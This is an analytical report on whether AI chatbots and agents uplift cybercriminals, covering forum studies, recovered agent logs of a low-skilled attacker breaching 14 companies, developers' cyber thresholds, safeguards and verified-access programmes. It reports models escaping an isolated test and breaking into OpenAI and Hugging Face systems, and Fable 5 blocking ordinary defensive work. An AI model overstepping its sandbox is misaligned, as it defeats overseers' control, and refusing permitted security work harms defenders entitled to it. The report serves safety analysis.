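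One forum user warned that people who don't know the basics can't tell which part of their code has broken, and will struggle even to ask the chatbot for a fix. The same weakness limited the inattentive user in the earlier five-step example. In the trials, this weakness was hard to separate from the effects of deadlines and unfamiliar tasks, but forum users had no deadline and had chosen their own projects.

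Beginners could also use somebody else's tool, an option that many trials leave out. Scripts for common attacks circulate on the forums, often for free once they have lost some of their value. A chatbot that helps someone write a mediocre version of such a script provides almost no uplift. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers value the company of other hackers as well as the knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for their company.

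AI was more useful for schemes that, like phishing, mainly need plausible content, and need it in large amounts. Forum users reported using it for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, although even these took a lot of human work.

RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* also concludes that AI has not yet fundamentally changed cybercrime. It argues that criminals usually innovate because they have lost a source of income, rather than because a new technology has appeared. If so, a better chatbot may change little while existing methods still make money.

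Forum posts leave out many of the people who matter most. The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and state-backed attackers. Some communities may also have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord, and people who have found a profitable method have a reason not to post about it.

Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful new method would normally produce a visible trade in tools and tutorials, and they found hardly any for AI-assisted hacking. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for AI than for earlier technology, because people who can get help directly from an ordinary AI service have little reason to buy it from a middleman. When forum users asked for AI-driven bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the mainstream companies' agents directly.

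Much of the study's main sample comes from a time when people used AI by copying code out of a chat window, so it is probably the best field evidence on text-only use, though mostly with models that are now old. The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads to see what had changed. Claude had become a common tool for ordinary coding, while beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from AI. People discussed agents mainly for routine administration and running bots.

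The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that researchers are telling industry "don't panic yet". They consider poorly secured AI systems in legitimate companies a more immediate danger than criminals' own use of AI.

### A low-skilled attacker with an agent

In June 2026, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described an attacker who seemed to be the sort of person the forum study had found struggling. He had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions.

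Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes logs that document one attacker's breaches of at least 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude did most of the technical work that he seemed unable to do himself. He also carelessly asked the same agent to edit his CV, which included his full name. The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

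The logs contain about 70 sessions for every known breach, so doing the same work by hand from written advice would have taken far more patience and skill. The attacker probably couldn't have done as well, although we can't tell from one case how far he would have got.

"Low-skilled" is also a relative term. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer whose server had been compromised, and the attacker had archives of other stolen installations. He knew how to obtain and reuse them, which the novices in RAND's trial might not have known. The researchers don't know how many similar people tried the same thing and failed.

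*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a report by Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined other recovered logs and found that attackers' existing ability largely determined what they achieved, even when an agent did the work. One attacker who understood little about programming got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic, and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. But he needed the model for every repair, and it increasingly resisted his requests. Another ran a bulk email operation and knew far more about email than about software. The AI built his system, then spent much of its time fixing problems its own changes had caused.

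These results are compatible with the OALABS case, in which Claude got an inexperienced person into 14 companies without giving him a reliable way to profit. Later attackers may have had fewer such difficulties. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Gambit Security traced breaches at 27 companies to AI agents.

Recovered logs are also skewed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers in the Talos study had exposed their records by accident, so more careful attackers are probably missing. Text-only users are likely missing too, because coding agents leave prompt logs on the machine where they run, while the provider normally keeps the record of a conversation in a web browser.

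### Why the records can disagree

Company records, forum posts and single cases can all be accurate and still point in different directions, because each picks out different people. Suppose 10,000 people try to use AI to break into companies, with these invented results:

| | Chatbot users | Agent users |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People who break into a company | 18 (0.2%) | 30 (3%) |
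| Banned accounts with detailed records | 160 | 640 |

A researcher reading forums would correctly find that AI had helped hardly anyone, since 99.5% of these people failed. An AI company would find that 80% of its well-documented offenders used agents, although only 10% of everyone who tried had used them. An investigator who recovered logs from a hacked server would probably find those of one of the 30 successful agent users, and would correctly report that an agent had carried out a serious attack.

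If agent users succeeded 15 times as often as chatbot users, none of the three would show it. Even that difference wouldn't prove that agents caused it, because more capable attackers might prefer agents.

The sources also address different questions. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed how cybercrime ordinarily works. One man's breaches of 14 companies can be disastrous for those companies without changing cybercrime as a whole. Anthropic's analysts asked which of the accounts they had caught looked most dangerous, and OALABS investigated what had happened on one server.

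Timing also explains some of the disagreement. The forum study's main sample ended in December 2025, while the OALABS attacker was using the stolen Claude installation in February 2026. His models were at least a generation behind the best available when OALABS published its report, and Anthropic found no use of its strongest models in the cyber operations it described in September. Records of attacks therefore lag behind what agents can do in tests, and low activity on a forum in one year is only weak evidence about the next year.

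For text-only use, the forum study deserves the most weight because so much of it concerns people copying from chatbots. Its main weakness is that it misses skilled attackers who work in private. Anthropic could partly fill that gap by publishing how many of its banned accounts used only chat, how they score without the interface points, and how many it can link to a confirmed break-in.

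## How should developers treat advice as opposed to action?

Records of attacks take months to appear, so AI companies have to decide how to protect a new model before they know how attackers will use it. Several have published thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. A model that only gives advice could reach some of these thresholds but not others.

### Whose threshold could a chatbot cross?

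OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and both depend on automation. According to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, a model is "High" if it could help scale up attacks by automating them end to end, or could automate the discovery and exploitation of significant vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a "Critical" model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

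For evidence, OpenAI relies on its own tests and on expert judgement. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI pointed to scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a newer model in November. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, and in September it confirmed that Astra was. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* cites an OpenAI vice president, who explained that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws with the right tools and access. The threshold therefore concerns what a model could do with tools, even if the company sells it without them. Offering Astra only in a plain chat window would be a safeguard, but the model would still count as Critical.

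An April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. A chatbot that let every skilled intruder work three times as fast would do a lot of damage but could fall below the framework's High threshold. OpenAI may yet address this, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

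Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model can cross the cyberattack threshold by giving advice or by taking action. The framework covers models that assist in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a cyberattack. A model crosses the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google looks for this with "early warning" tests, in which the model gets suitable scaffolding and computing power, and also considers expert assessments, outside evaluations and what happens after release.

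Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Suppose 10% of attackers succeed with a search engine, 20% with existing chatbots and 22% with a new one. The new chatbot's uplift is 12 percentage points on Google's baseline, but only 2 if the baseline includes existing chatbots. Google takes those chatbots into account later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if another company's equally capable model has weaker protection.

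Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has one threshold for offensive cyber operations and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons threshold explicitly concerns advice. A model crosses it by providing "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon, beyond what public research and tools already allow. A text-only model could cross this threshold. A cyber threshold based on advice would also cover chatbots, although much of Amazon's cyber evidence for Nova Premier came from capture-the-flag challenges, which measure what the model can complete by itself.

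Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage their users, and for automated research, but not for cyber offence. That is covered by a separate framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with a Californian law and which sorts models' abilities into tiers. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, is a better guide to what worries it. Anthropic scores how far the model's output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and separately how little human effort a working attack would then need, so both help and action raise the rating. The score for help falls if an expert has to sort the useful outputs from the useless ones, much as Heelan had to with o3's reports.

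The companies' differences are unsurprising. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry group treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but setting thresholds and testing for them are difficult.

### What each safeguard can detect

A company that decides a model needs protection can use several safeguards, which work from different information.

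| Safeguard | Information available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The conversation so far | A purpose the user doesn't mention |
| Filter on requests and answers | The text going in and out | Harmful requests worded like ordinary ones |
| Verification of professionals | The user's identity, employer and record | A stolen account, or a professional who turns to crime |
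| Monitoring of accounts | Requests over days or months | An attacker who uses several accounts or providers |
| Limits on tools | Commands, targets and results | Commands the user runs somewhere else |

The filter is usually a small AI system called a classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* explains that a classifier detects potentially harmful requests or answers and stops the main model from responding. For Claude Fable 5, a widely available model, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Writing ransomware is prohibited, developing exploits is high-risk dual use, looking for flaws that other models can already find is low-risk dual use, and asking about old vulnerabilities is benign.

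These categories do not match the distinction between advice and action. Anthropic blocks exploits, even though an exploit is only text until somebody runs it, and allows installing security updates, which means running commands on real machines.

A classifier often has little evidence of a user's intent. Suppose 10,000 people ask how a known flaw in a home router works, and 10 of them plan to break into someone else's. A filter that stops 9 of the 10 attackers and 5% of everyone else will block about 509 people, 500 of them innocent. Even these rates are optimistic, because an attacker can ask exactly the same question as an owner. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that models complied much more often when a request left out its malicious purpose. Anthropic notes that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authority, and neither needs to appear in the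 request.

Watching an account over time helps because weak signs add up. Suppose the same user later asks how to hide a program from antivirus software, then how to reach a second machine, then how to copy files without being noticed. If each request is ten times as common among attackers as among other users, and the signs are independent, the chance that this user is an attacker rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. But penetration testers ask for the same things in the same order, so the sequence does little to distinguish them from attackers.

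Execution provides much better evidence, because an agent's commands may reveal the target's address, whose password it is using and whether it has started copying data. But by then the intruder may already be inside. More than half of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed had used Claude to help collect data from compromised machines. Banning an account afterwards doesn't return the data, but refusing an earlier question might have prevented the theft.

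A provider can also try to interrupt an agent while it works. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of Astra agents, including during training and testing, and can stop high-risk activity. This monitoring takes a lot of extra computing, about 20% by Constantin's estimate.

Confining an agent's tools can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test that was supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models had reduced safeguards for the test and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A model without tools could not have done this. Withholding tools gives weaker protection when outside users run the model, since they can often connect their own.

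### The cost to defenders

Safeguards on advice get in the way of defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, Münch says his security team's daily work is to reason about how attackers exploit flaws and to test defences until they break. He says this overlaps "almost perfectly" with what an attacker would do.

Anthropic deliberately adds a "safety margin" to its classifiers, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5 also blocks penetration testing and bug bounty hunting, which are both ordinary paid work.

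In June 2026 Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had diverted his routine work on incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these diversions were mistakes by its own standard. At the time, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. We can infer little from that figure about how often defenders were diverted. If 2% of all sessions involved security work and the filter diverted every one, the total could still be under 5%.

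Others complain that the restrictions help attackers. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, which sells security products and had just gained special access to Claude, told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". A blogger objects in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic restricts its Mythos 5 model while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, is free. AISI found that two downloadable models trailed hosted ones by four to five months, which suggests a short delay that defenders can use. These accounts show that the problem is real, but nobody has published how much defensive work the filters stop.

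### Verified access

Companies try to reduce this cost by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids, with permission |
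| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house testers applying for Red Team Access must prove that the company has a serious security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show their skill through certificates, published work or a past report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

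The programme also depends on watching what approved users do. Most must let Anthropic retain their data, and every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Organisations must replace the keys that give software access to Claude at least every seven days, and stricter rules begin on 15 December. These precautions make sense because the attacker in the OALABS case was using a stolen Claude installation, and a verified account would be worth more to such an attacker than an ordinary one.

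The checks exclude some honest people. A penetration tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access, and a small firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Red tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development and a Blue tier for defensive work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* reports that a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Blue users.

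Such access could have large benefits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are also why OpenAI doesn't offer the model to everyone.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer that lets people download its model loses most of these safeguards, because it can no longer verify users, monitor their accounts or withhold tools. Google warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, may let people remove any safeguards, including refusals learned in training.

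Developers can't treat a downloadable model as text-only. Because they can't recall it after release, they have to test it beforehand with good tools and with refusals disabled, and allow for better scaffolding that someone may write later.

Services that run downloadable models for paying customers could take over some of the monitoring. OpenAI wants governments to require these services to secure the systems they control. That would affect attackers who rent computing power from a cooperative service, but not those who own suitable machines.

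Google is willing to release a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and may accept weaker security if similar models are already poorly protected. Each decision can be reasonable while the total risk keeps rising, because every release makes the next one look less important. Anthropic tries to limit this effect in its policy on catastrophic risks by promising to acknowledge significant risks from its models, even when those risks add little to the risks from competitors' models.

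### A release decision

Suppose a company wants to release a hosted, chat-only model that explains software flaws well. It has run a trial with 120 novices. Of the 60 with only a search engine, 18 completed a practice attack (30%), compared with 22 of the 60 who also had the model (37%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the model to 23 points better.

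A permissive evaluator would probably approve the release, because the best estimate is a gain of 7 points on a practice system and maintainers would benefit from clear explanations of flaws in their code. The evaluator would still require the company to block finished exploits, monitor accounts and withdraw the model if serious misuse appeared. The 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework offers some support for this approach in its prediction that people will notice small-scale misuse of hosted models before it becomes large. Early detection is less likely with text-only use, however, because the attack takes place on computers the provider can't see.

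A cautious evaluator would point out that the trial can't exclude a gain of 20 points, and might require the whole interval to lie below a limit of, say, 10 points. If the model had no effect, a trial would need about 330 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. If the model added 5 points, the trial would need about 1,370 per group. The permissive evaluator could fairly reply that nobody will run a trial with 2,700 people for every new model, so the requirement amounts to a ban.

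The cautious evaluator could accept other evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a structured argument that starts with the ways a model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and links the results to a claim that the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to identify the stages of an attack where AI help would matter most. For a model that can only describe actions, that would mean testing it with skilled attackers as well as novices, on the hardest stages, with refusals switched off. Evaluators would also need to test the model with tools, because users may add them. If the model did poorly in all of these tests, that would be more reassuring than the same result from a much larger trial with novices alone.

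Better tests could resolve the disagreement about what the model can do, but not about how to weigh the harm. Suppose both evaluators accept a 10% chance that the model will cause $500 million in losses, and expect it to save defenders $60 million. The permissive evaluator approves because the expected loss is $50 million. The cautious evaluator counts victims' losses twice, because the victims never agreed to the risk, and refuses because the expected loss is then $100 million. They would still disagree if further tests confirmed the 10% chance. If the tests reduced it to 2%, the expected loss would be $10 million, or $20 million counted twice, and both would approve.

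A staged release makes the most sense for this hosted model. The company could offer explanations of known flaws to everyone, limit exploit development to verified users, and use the first months to run tests with skilled attackers. It couldn't do the same with a downloadable version, so the cautious evaluator's tests with tools would have to come before release.
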